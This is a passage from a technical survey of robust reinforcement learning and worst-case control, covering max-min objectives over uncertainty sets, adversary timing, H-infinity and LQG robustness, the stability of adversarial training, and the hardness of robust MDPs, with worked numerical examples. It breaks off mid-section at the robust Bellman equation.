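# Worst-case guarantees in reinforcement learning: robust control, adversarially chosen environments and the cost of pessimism

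## What it means to judge a policy by its worst environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Each action earns a reward and changes the situation the decision maker faces next. Standard methods look for the decision rule that earns the most reward on average in one environment, usually a simulator or a model fitted to data. The rule then has to work somewhere else, such as on a physical robot, in a warehouse whose customers have changed their habits, or on patients who differ from those in the records.

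Robust reinforcement learning starts from a set of environments, any of which might be the real one. It scores each policy by its average reward in the environment in the set that is worst for it, then searches for the policy with the best score. This guarantees a minimum average reward if the real environment is in the set, but usually lowers performance in the environment that seemed most likely.

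### Policies, environments and the max-min objective

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a stock-keeping problem, the state is the number of items on the shelf, the action is the size of the next order, the reward is the day's profit, and the kernel describes random demand.

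A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything seen so far. Both kinds may randomise. Running a policy π in an environment with kernel P produces a random stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return is the average of their weighted sum:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all chance events, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, which is 10 in this case.

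If the designer knows P, the task is to maximise R(π, P) over policies. In practice P is estimated from records or a simulator, and the best single estimate is called the nominal model. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) described the common practice at the start of the 2000s as ignoring the estimation error and optimising as though the nominal model were true. The resulting policy can perform badly because the best policy may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which is the starting point of *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). One reason for this sensitivity is that an error in one of a state's transition probabilities affects the outcome every time the process passes through that state, so small errors can add up over the horizon.

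The robust approach replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U, the collection of kernels over which the worst case is taken. One simple construction, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses to introduce the subject, admits every kernel whose entries all lie within some ε of the nominal ones. The number ε is then the radius of the set, and the designer can make it smaller for transitions with many observations behind them. A set can also be a short list of rival models. Either way, the objective is

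max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in U of R(π, P) ]

The expression in brackets is the robust value of the policy π, and an MDP with this objective is a robust MDP. Most of the theory assumes that the rewards are known and only the kernel is uncertain. Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards separately, as the somewhat easier case.

### A choice between two actions

The smallest useful example is a single choice between two actions. The action "safe" always gives a reward of 5. The action "fast" gives a reward of 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The nominal estimate is p = 0.9, but the designer is sure only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.95.

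Fast is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 under the nominal model, so a designer who trusts the estimate picks fast. Under the worst-case rule, the value of fast is its return at the least favourable p in the interval, which is 10 × 0.4 = 4. Safe is worth 5 at every p, so the rule selects safe. Randomising does not help, because choosing fast with probability q and safe otherwise has a worst-case value of 5 − q, which is highest at q = 0.

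This caution gives up 4 of the 9 units available if the nominal estimate is right, and gains 1 if p is really 0.4. Whether that is a sensible trade depends on how plausible 0.4 is, but the worst-case rule doesn't use that information. It treats every p in the interval as possible and none as more likely than another. A designer who considered every p in the interval equally likely would use the average p of 0.675, value fast at 6.75 and choose it.

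The decision depends only on L, the lower end of the interval, so in a case like this one, whoever sets the boundary of the set also makes the decision. Fast has a robust value of 10L, so the choice flips from safe to fast once L passes 0.5. Moving the upper end from 0.95 to 1, or the nominal estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, doesn't change the choice. Under the nominal model, the worst-case rule gives up 4 units when L = 0.49 and none when L = 0.51.

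### The floor, and the condition attached to it

The guarantee that a robust value provides takes two lines to prove. Suppose the true kernel P* belongs to U.

1. The robust value of π is the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U.
2. P* is one of those kernels, so R(π, P*) is at least that minimum.

The true return is therefore at least the robust value. The argument works for any policy, optimised or not, and for any set of environments. Maximising over policies adds only that no other policy has a higher robust value.

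If P* lies outside U, the robust value guarantees nothing about the policy's actual return. Suppose the designer had chosen the interval from 0.6 to 0.95. Fast would then have a robust value of 6 and be selected. If the true p is 0.2, fast returns 2, which is below its floor of 6 and below the 5 that safe would have returned. Neither the proof nor the optimisation would reveal the error. A wider set is more likely to include the truth, but a minimum over more kernels can only stay the same or fall, so a more reliable floor may also be a lower one. Over the full interval from 0 to 1, for example, fast has a floor of 0.

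When the set is built from data, the condition holds only with some probability. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1−β. They then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. In an exercise, Grand-Clément asks readers to show that the policy's true return reaches its computed robust value with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The probability is "at least" that high because the bound always holds when the set contains the true kernel and may also hold when it doesn't. This probability is over data drawn from one fixed kernel, so the guarantee does not cover a warehouse whose demand shifts after the records end.

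A worst-case guarantee can be valid and still fail to distinguish a better policy from a worse one. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give a two-state example in which one action reaches the rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action reaches that state, so every policy has a robust value of zero and the max-min objective ranks them equally, even though the second action is better at every other value of ξ. Abate and colleagues propose a tie-break: among the policies with the best worst case, choose one for which no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the set and better in at least one.

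### Doubt about the model and chance within it

The example with p involves both chance within a model and doubt about the model itself. Because of chance, even a designer who knew that p was exactly 0.9 could not tell whether the next attempt at fast would succeed. Doubt about the model means not knowing whether p is 0.9 or 0.4. Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis, using "uncertainty" for random quantities whose probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. The later literature mostly dropped this vocabulary, and an "uncertainty set" in a robust MDP describes what Iyengar called ambiguity.

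The max-min objective averages over chance and takes the minimum over models, so it guarantees only an average return. With p between 0.6 and 0.95, fast has a robust value of 6, but a single attempt can still return nothing, with a probability of up to 0.4. Someone who cannot tolerate a single failure needs a criterion that also penalises the spread of returns within a model. A thousand more trials would narrow the interval for p, but the result of the next attempt would still depend on chance.

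### Who moves first, and what the adversary sees

Researchers often describe the objective as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and an adversary, often called "nature", sees it and responds with the worst kernel in the set. Iyengar sets out this order, and an example from Grand-Clément shows why it matters. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. The two possible kernels differ only in which action leads to the good state. If the designer could see the kernel before choosing a policy, the policy would reach the good state on every round. When the designer must choose first, a policy that always takes the same action gets no reward, because the adversary picks the kernel in which that action leads to the bad state. The best stationary policy flips a fair coin at each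 visit to the start state and reaches the good state half the time.

The coin helps only if the adversary cannot see how it lands. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose outcomes both depend on one unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary that sees the action before setting the number chooses 0.9 to hurt the first action and 0.1 to hurt the second, which holds the expected reward to 55. An adversary that has to set the number beforehand does best with 0.5, and the expected reward is 75 whichever action follows. The interval and the rewards are the same in both versions, so the difference of 20 comes from what the adversary sees before it chooses. Suilen and colleagues note that papers often leave this assumption implicit.

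The adversary is a way of computing a minimum, and using it doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. Abate and colleagues object that thinking in terms of an adversary still leads to excess caution. Wind does not change direction in response to a drone's flight plan, they argue, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. The floor still holds, since the two-line proof makes no assumption about motives, but the objection does bear on whether to choose the policy with the highest floor.

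### When the adversary chooses

The definition so far assumes a static adversary, which picks one kernel and keeps it throughout. A dynamic adversary may pick a different kernel from the set at every step. An intermediate adversary keeps the kernel fixed during an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, but may change it before the next.

Grand-Clément's two-kernel example shows how much the robust value depends on the timing of the adversary's choice. With γ = 0.9, reaching the good state on every round would return about 4.74, and the coin-flipping policy gets half of that, 2.37. Against a static adversary, a history-dependent policy can do much better. It flips the coin once, and from then on repeats that action if it led to the good state or uses the other if it did not. This works because the first outcome identifies the kernel. The policy's return is 4.29 under either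 kernel, so that is its robust value.

The same learning policy does far worse against a dynamic adversary, because what it learns about the environment is no use if the environment can change at the next step. Once the policy has settled on an action, the adversary switches to the other kernel and the policy never reaches the good state again, which leaves it with 0.45 from the first round. Coin-flipping still earns 2.37, and no policy has a higher worst-case return.

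The per-episode adversary has features of both. If the episodes are long enough that discounting makes their tails negligible, a policy that starts afresh in each one still earns 4.29, because the kernel stays fixed while the policy learns and then uses what it learned. A learner that carried its conclusion over from one episode could earn nothing in the next. A single robust value doesn't fully describe how well a learner does over many episodes, so theorists measure regret, the shortfall from a stated comparison policy.

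So the guaranteed value depends on when the adversary can change the kernel, as well as on the set U. A robust value computed for a static adversary may not hold if the environment drifts during the run, even if every kernel it passes through belongs to U. A value computed for a dynamic adversary also holds against a static one, because a dynamic adversary can always repeat the same choice. A policy's dynamic value is therefore never above its static value.

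The static version is the natural choice when the doubt comes from estimating a fixed kernel with too little data. Iyengar agreed, in a passage quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), but used the dynamic version as a tractable substitute because computing the static version's optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. For stationary policies, the two versions have the same value if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary picks the transitions of each state-action pair independently of the others. The worst dynamic response to a stationary policy is then to repeat one kernel. The gap between 2.37 and 4.29 appears only when policies are allowed to learn as they go. A designer who solves the dynamic problem for a fixed but unknown environment still gets a valid lower bound on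 performance, but may give up the benefit of learning.

### Where the idea came from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcome in work published between 1939 and 1950. He studied a single decision made without knowing the state of the world, much like the choice between safe and fast. In 1951, Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret, which scores a decision by how far it falls short of the best one available in the same state of the world.

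Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, applied the rule to sequential problems. For discounted MDPs with finitely many states, they adapted policy iteration, a standard method that improves a policy in rounds, to a pessimistic max-min objective and an optimistic max-max one. They also considered a Bayesian formulation, which puts a probability distribution over the unknown kernel, and used the max-min and max-max policies to bound its value from below and above. Meanwhile, control engineers were developing their own worst-case methods, of which H-infinity control for linear systems became the best known. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, gave faster numerical procedures for MDPs whose sets of possible transition probabilities are described by linear inequalities. They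 thought this form suited statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood.

Iyengar found that the work of this period did not explain how to construct the set from data, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times the effort of solving the ordinary one. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui solved both problems in reports from 2002 that became journal articles in 2005. They built the sets from the confidence regions of the estimated probabilities and showed that the worst-case calculation then adds only modestly to the work, typically by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with getting these computational results first. He says his own paper's contribution was to prove that the step-by-step calculation gives the robust value and to identify rectangularity as the condition that makes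 it do so.

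## Linear control problems that can be solved exactly

Control engineers came to the worst-case objective through a different kind of problem, in which the state is usually a list of continuous quantities, such as an aircraft's height and speed. They count costs instead of rewards, so the controller minimises and the adversary maximises. In the simplest case, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, and the cost is quadratic in both. For these problems, a designer can calculate the ordinary optimum, the worst-case optimum and the controllers in between, and therefore exactly how much ordinary performance is lost in exchange for robustness.

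### Why control theory turned to worst cases

In the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, the controller sees the whole state and multiplies it by a constant, called the gain, to set the input. A system is stable if the state settles down when nothing disturbs it, and unstable if the state grows without limit. In continuous time, LQR stays stable under large errors in the strength of its actuators. Postlethwaite (2000) says in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* that stability is guaranteed if the gain in an input channel rises by any amount or falls by up to half. A digital controller's tolerance approaches these limits as it samples the state more often.

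Most real controllers have only noisy measurements of part of the state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from these measurements and a model, then treats the estimate as the true state. This minimises the average cost if the model is right. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the design has no guaranteed margins if the model is wrong.

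Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one input and one measurement. A number q sets how heavily the cost penalises the state, and a number σ sets the strength of the random disturbance. The optimal control gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q) for both state variables, and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The system can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

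1 + (1 − m)df  and  d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, so m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator slightly more than 1% stronger than expected makes the optimal controller unstable, and larger values of q and σ bring the upper limit arbitrarily close to 1. A low penalty on control effort and a high assumed noise level both make the system in this example more fragile, although Doyle remarked that designers had often treated them as ways to make a system less sensitive.

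A counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical LQG designs are fragile. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

An average-cost criterion requires the designer to know how the disturbance's power is spread over slow and fast fluctuations. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) instead measured how strongly the system responds to a disturbance at each frequency and looked for the controller with the lowest peak. This peak became known as the H-infinity norm. For a stable linear system, it equals the largest possible amplification of a disturbance, which is the square root of the ratio of output energy to input energy, where energy is a sum of squares over time. Zames also showed that uncertainty about the controlled system reduces what feedback can achieve.

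### A game in which disturbances have a price

H-infinity control has an equivalent form as a game between the controller and the disturbance. A disturbance of unlimited size could do unlimited damage, so the game charges for it. With a state x, a control input u and a disturbance w, the controller tries to minimise, and the disturbance to maximise, the total

sum over all steps of [ x² + u² − γ²w² ]

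Control theorists call γ the attenuation level. It is unrelated to the discount factor, which is also written γ. If the system starts at x = 0 and the controller can keep the total at or below zero for every disturbance, then the cost, the sum of x² + u², is at most γ² times the disturbance's energy, so the amplification is at most γ. A smaller γ penalizes disturbances less, so the controller has to be more robust. If γ is too small, no controller can keep the total bounded. As γ goes to infinity, the worst-case disturbance shrinks to zero and the solution becomes LQR.

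The disturbance in this game can respond to the state and the input at every step, so it is a dynamic adversary. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) solve a version with both random noise and an adversary, for any number of state variables. They work backwards in time, which leads to a standard matrix equation called a Riccati equation. They also consider an adversary with a fixed budget of average power, where their algorithm solves the game with different penalties on the disturbance's power until the worst disturbance uses exactly the budget.

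### The whole trade-off in one variable

Take a single state variable that follows

x′ = x + u + w

where x′ is the next state and the cost of each step is x² + u². Here x could be the deviation of a temperature from its target and u the correction. A controller with gain k sets u = −kx, so that x′ = (1 − k)x + w.

Consider random disturbances first, independent from step to step, with mean zero and variance 1. In the long run the variance V of the state satisfies V = (1 − k)²V + 1, which gives V = 1/(k(2 − k)). The average cost per step is therefore

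(1 + k²) / (k(2 − k))

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + k = 1, so the nominal optimum has a gain of 0.618. Its average cost is 1.618.

For any gain k up to 1, the worst disturbance is a long steady push. If w = 1 at every step, the state settles at 1/k and the control input at −1. The cost per step is then 1 + 1/k² for one unit of disturbance energy, so the amplification is √(1 + 1/k²). This is 1.902 for the nominal optimum and falls to √2, or 1.414, at k = 1, where the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step. With a gain above 1, the controller overshoots, an alternating push becomes the worst disturbance, and the amplification rises again. The most robust gain is therefore 1, and its average cost under random noise is 2. More complicated controllers would not help, because a fixed gain is optimal for both objectives when the controller observes the state.

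The game supplies the controllers in between. Let Px² be its value when the current state is x.

1. Once the controller has chosen u, the disturbance maximises P(x + u + w)² − γ²w². If P is less than γ², the best choice is w = P(x + u)/(γ² − P), and the result is M(x + u)² with M = γ²P/(γ² − P).
2. The controller anticipates this and minimises u² + M(x + u)², which gives a gain of k = M/(1 + M).
3. Putting this gain back into the total gives P = 1 + k. Combining the three equations leaves P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1).

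At γ² = 4 the right-hand side is 4/3, so P = 1.758 and the gain is 0.758. At γ² = 2 the solution is P = 2, which violates the condition P < γ², so γ² must be greater than 2. The same formulas give the other rows of the table.

| Energy price γ² | Gain | Average cost | Increase over the optimum | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | – | 1.902 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% | 1.803 |
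| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 3.4% | 1.655 |
| 2.5 | 0.884 | 1.806 | 11.6% | 1.509 |
| 2 (limit) | 1.000 | 2.000 | 23.6% | 1.414 |

As this system is made more robust, its average cost rises slowly at first and then much faster. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 0.758 achieves half of the possible reduction in amplification and increases the average cost by 3.4%. Achieving the other half adds a further 20 percentage points. The average cost is flat around its minimum, so the first small increases in gain barely raise it, while amplification falls fastest there.

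### Wrong models as disturbances

The amplification also determines how wrong the model can be before the system becomes unstable. Suppose the real system is x′ = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u, while the designer believes that a and b are zero. The prediction error at each step is ax + bu, which acts like a disturbance that the system itself generates. The small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966, guarantees stability if the error's amplification times the controlled system's amplification is below 1. In this example, the error's amplification is √(a² + b²).

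The nominal controller therefore tolerates every error smaller than 1/1.902, or 0.526, and the most robust controller tolerates every error smaller than 0.707. These limits are exact here, because an error of that size can bring each controller to the edge of instability. For the nominal controller, this happens when the state's coefficient is 1.447 instead of 1 and the actuator has 72% of its expected strength. For the most robust controller, it happens at a coefficient of 1.5 and half the expected strength. The reciprocal of the amplification is the radius of the uncertainty set within which the controller is guaranteed to be stable. The theorem also covers errors that are nonlinear or have memory, if their amplification is below the same limit.

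### Which systems make robustness expensive

Lee and colleagues bound the same trade-off for systems with many state variables, measuring how much the robust controller's cost exceeds LQR's when only random noise is present. For a given system, both their upper and lower bounds on this extra cost shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ as γ increases. The scalar system follows this rule closely. Raising γ² from 10 to 100 cuts its extra cost from 0.0070 to 0.00006, a factor of about 110.

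Two properties of the system determine how severe the trade-off is. The first is controllability, which measures how far a given amount of control energy can move the state in each direction. The upper bound on the trade-off's severity grows when the controller can hardly move the state in at least one direction. The second is how easily disturbances move the state while the nominal controller is running, and the lower bound grows with the square of this quantity.

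Lee and colleagues tested how controllability affects a system with two variables, in which the input acts on the second variable and the second drives the first with strength ρ. They varied ρ from 0.3 to 1.2 and gave the adversary an average power of 0.1. The gap between the nominal and the robust controller narrowed steadily as ρ rose, but beyond a certain point the control costs stopped falling because a larger ρ also passes on more of the disturbance.

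*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy measurements. The trade-off is severe when the measurements carry little information about some part of the state. In the paper's simulations of controllers that must first estimate the state, poor controllability and poor measurement compounded each other.

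The bounds are better for comparing systems than for predicting a cost. They hold only when γ is large enough, so they describe the first part of the trade-off, where added robustness raises the cost only slightly, and may not apply to the last part, where it raises the cost much more. In a scalar estimation problem, the lower bound followed the true extra error closely, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. Lee and colleagues prove the bounds for a fixed penalty on disturbances, and only conjecture that the same properties matter when the adversary has a fixed budget.

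In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues compared complete controllers on a simulated linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight. Their moderately robust "mixed" controller was designed for random noise plus an adversary of average power 0.5. Under pure random noise, the ordinary optimum was best and the mixed design came close to it. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the mixed design beat the ordinary optimum, a pure H-infinity controller and an older compromise between the two. It also did best against the worst-case adversary, as expected, because it was designed for that case.

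In a more telling test from the 2023 paper, a controller balances a pole on a cart using a camera that watches one point on the pole. Lee and colleagues designed the controllers on a linear approximation and ran them on the nonlinear equations of motion, with a little random noise and no adversary. The robust controller had a clearly lower average cost than LQG for all three camera settings, and the gap grew as the camera watched a lower, less informative point. The bounds on how much robustness adds to average cost assume a correct model, whereas the model in this test was slightly wrong.

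### From H-infinity control to reinforcement learning

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the system's equations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya (2005) turned the H-infinity game into a learning method for cases in which a learner has to find the controller by trial and error. Their earlier conference paper of the same title describes the method and its first tests.

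The method adds a penalty for the disturbance, γ²w², to the ordinary reward, so a disturbance lowers the total only if it reduces the ordinary reward by more than γ²w². Three components learn at the same time. A critic estimates the long-run value of each state, an actor chooses the control input and a "disturber" chooses the disturbance. The actor and the disturber both try small random variations of their current behaviour. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards its variation and the disturber shifts away from its own.

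Morimoto and Doya first tested the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and the exact solution is available. They started the learner from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. The learned value function converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the learned control and disturbance came close to the exact ones.

In the second test the learner had to swing the pendulum up from below, which is a fully nonlinear task. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust and a standard controller on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned the task, and the standard one needed fewer swings. When they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still swung the pendulum up and the standard one failed. As in the linear theory, the robust controller did slightly worse under the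 nominal model and much better under a different one, but this result comes from one task and one changed setting.

### How adversarial training can destabilise a linear system

Later work trained neural networks against learned adversaries. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains the adversary and the controller in turn, holding the other fixed each time. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) tests this scheme on linear-quadratic games, where it can be compared with the exact answer. The tests use exact gradients, so sampling error cannot explain any failure.

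Their example has one state variable, which grows by a factor of 2.7 per step without control. If K is the controller's gain and L the adversary's, the state is multiplied at each step by

2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The solution of the game is K = −5.50 and L = 0.88. Zhang and colleagues started from K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the factor is 0.63 and the system is comfortably stable. They then improved the adversary with the controller fixed. L kept rising until the system became unstable, and the adversary had no best response at which it could stop. The problem is that K = −4.6 keeps the system stable only when nobody is disturbing it. If disturbances are measured by their price in the game, this controller's worst-case amplification is about 1.33, so the adversary always gains more than it pays.

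A better starting point did not solve the problem. At K = −6.6 the amplification is about 0.95, and the adversary's best response converged to L = −2.56. When Zhang and colleagues fixed that adversary and improved the controller, the controller drifted into instability. This happened because the game subtracts a penalty on the disturbance from the controller's cost, and a fixed adversary's disturbance grows in proportion to the state. Once K is weaker than about −3.5, the penalty exceeds the combined cost of the state and the control input, so a growing state lowers the controller's total cost.

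The repair restricts the starting controller and changes the order of training. The starting controller must satisfy a condition that Zhang and colleagues call robust stability, meaning that the system is stable without disturbances and its worst-case amplification is below 1 when signals are scaled by the weights in the game's objective. During training, the adversary finds its best response to the current controller before each small controller update. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, every controller in the sequence satisfies the condition and the sequence converges to the solution of the game. After N steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/N.

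To find a suitable starting controller, Zhang and colleagues propose taking any stable controller and adjusting it until its amplification falls below 1. This worked from K = −4.6, and even simple alternation, with one step for each player, then converged. They do not prove that the adjustment always succeeds, and it requires calculating or estimating the amplification. Other training schedules usually worked from a robustly stable start, but some failed, and the paper does not establish exactly which conditions they need.

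A related difficulty arises when the designer sets a limit on amplification and minimises the average cost within it. In plain LQR, the cost goes to infinity as the controller approaches instability, which keeps a learner that reduces the cost in small steps from reaching it. The average cost stays finite at the amplification limit, so small steps can carry the learner past it. In the scalar example, a limit of 1.655 requires a gain of at least 0.758, but the average cost at that gain is only 1.67 and keeps falling as the gain drops further. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) studies this problem with an upper bound on the average cost as the objective. It proves that two gradient methods still stay within the limit at every step and reach the global optimum.

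### Nonlinear and larger problems

The negative results in this literature apply more widely than the positive ones. General methods have to handle linear systems too, so a method that fails on one of them has no general guarantee. Doyle's counterexample and the failures of alternating training therefore count against any claim that optimal control or adversarial training is robust in general. A proof that a method succeeds on linear systems, however, doesn't show that it works on nonlinear ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper listed this among its limitations, since few real systems have dynamics that are linear everywhere.

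A linear guarantee can still apply to a nonlinear system if the designer treats the difference between the linear model and the system as a disturbance and can bound it. The range of states the guarantee covers depends on how quickly that difference grows. A linear model of a pendulum takes the pull of gravity to be proportional to the angle from upright, but it is proportional to the sine of the angle. The error is less than 5% of the linear term at 30 degrees and 36% at 90 degrees, so a controller that tolerates only small errors may have a guarantee for balancing the pendulum but not for swinging it up.

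The exact solutions also depend on the value of a linear-quadratic game always being a quadratic function of the state, so a single matrix describes it, however large the state space. For a general nonlinear system, a partial differential equation replaces the Riccati equation. Yang et al. (2019), in *Data Driven Robust Control*, note that this equation may have no analytic solution, and that solving it backwards in time often becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. Researchers then use approximations. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) computes an approximate worst-case value function over a bounded region of states, and *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) trains neural networks on the H-infinity game to control a quadrotor.

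An approximate solution does not give the exact trade-off curve, and its adversary may be a poor guide to the worst case, since a trained adversary that finds no damaging disturbance may just have learned badly. An adversary can also be too strong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that, in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that an overly strong adversary can make the final policy less robust.

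## Planning theorems when the set of environments is known

Linear-quadratic problems have exact solutions because one matrix describes the value of every state. A general MDP has no such formula, so a designer has to compute robust values numerically. Planning theory assumes that the uncertainty set is known and covers how hard this computation is and what form the best policy takes, both of which depend mainly on the shape of the set.

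### Why arbitrary sets are hard

The return of a stationary policy under a single kernel is the solution of a system of linear equations, one per state. The policy's robust value is its lowest return over all kernels in the set, and finding it can be NP-hard even when the set is convex.

Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard puzzle. Given n points and some one-way links between them, the puzzle is to decide whether a round trip can visit every point exactly once. The proof turns any such puzzle into a robust value:

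1. Each point becomes a state. There is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The process starts in a "home" state, which pays 1 at every visit, and all other states pay nothing.
2. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the given links and in which the probabilities of entering each state add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it always do.
3. The adversary wants the process to come home as rarely as possible. Under the condition on entering probabilities, the process spends equal time in all the states it can reach from home, so the average gap between visits is at most n steps.
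4. For a given average gap, discounting makes the return lowest when the gap never varies. The robust value is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this number only if the process comes home after exactly n steps every time.
5. Every kernel in the set is a mixture of deterministic ones that send the states round closed loops. If any of these had a loop through home shorter than n, the process would sometimes return early. The robust value therefore reaches 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the links allow a round trip through all n points.

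With four points and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.91. If the links form a ring, the adversary achieves this bound. If the links only connect the points in two separate pairs, the process returns to its starting point every second step and the robust value is 5.26. A fast method for computing robust values over every set of this kind would therefore solve every Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out fast methods for particular sets.

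When the set contains only two transition kernels, computing a stationary policy's worst case takes two ordinary policy evaluations, but finding the policy with the best worst case is still NP-hard in general.

Unknown rewards are much easier to handle than unknown transition probabilities. A policy's return is the sum of all rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it, so it is linear in the rewards. If the true rewards are on a finite list of candidates, a linear program finds the policy with the best worst-case return. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they are multiplied together over successive steps.

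### What memory adds

When the set of environments is arbitrary, the best policy may also need memory. In Grand-Clément's two-kernel example, action one leads from the start state to the good state with probability p, and action two does so with probability 1 − p. The two kernels are p = 0 and p = 1. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses each action with equal probability on every round and guarantees a return of ½ × γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37. A policy that uses the first round to find out which action works guarantees γ[½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)], or 4.29.

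This gain disappears if the set contains every p from 0 to 1. At p = ½, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so every policy returns 2.37. That is therefore the most any policy can guarantee, and choosing between the actions by coin flip on every round achieves it.

Against a static adversary, the learning policy guarantees 2.37 over the larger set, as coin-flipping does, and it does better than coin-flipping at every p other than ½. It settles on action one with probability p and on action two with probability 1 − p, so from the second round on it reaches the good state with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 its return is 3.60, compared with 2.37 for coin-flipping. The two policies tie under the max-min objective, so a designer would need a tie-break to select the learning policy, such as the one Abate and colleagues propose.

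### Rectangular sets

A set of transition kernels is state-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices in other states. This means that for any two kernels in the set, a third kernel that copies each state's transitions from one or the other is also in the set. A set is state-action-rectangular if the same holds when transitions are copied separately for each state-action pair. Every state-action-rectangular set is also state-rectangular.

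The two-kernel set is state-rectangular because only the start state has uncertain transitions, but it is not state-action-rectangular because the same p governs both actions. The smallest state-action-rectangular set that contains it also includes a kernel in which both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy has a robust value of zero over that larger set. The set in the Hamiltonian cycle proof is not rectangular in either sense, because the condition on entering a state involves the transitions out of all the others.

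When a set is not rectangular, a designer can sometimes hedge between states. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a single decision and an unknown p between 0 and 1. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − p on average. In state B, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2p − 1. A designer who is certain to start in B should choose the safe action, because the risky one gives −1 if p = 0.

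Now suppose that the process starts in A or B with equal probability. The risky action in B can then offset low rewards in A, because it gives a high reward when p is high, which is when A gives a low one. Choosing it half the time in B guarantees an average of 0.25, while always choosing the safe action guarantees only 0. The best behaviour in B therefore depends on the chance of having started in A. If each state had its own p, the adversary would choose p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, and the risky action would no longer help.

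Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve an MDP, chooses the action in each state by considering only what can happen after that state. It cannot hedge against the possibility that the process started in a different state, so it gives the right answer only when such hedging has no value.

### The robust Bellman equation

When the designer's policy is stationary and the set of environments is state-rectangular, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its action in each state is a choice of transitions out of that state, and its reward is the negative of the designer's. Rectangularity is essential because the decision maker in an ordinary MDP can choose an action in each state without restricting the choices in other states. An ordinary MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, so one fixed kernel is the worst for the designer's policy wherever the process starts.

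When the designer also optimises, the value v(s) of each state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

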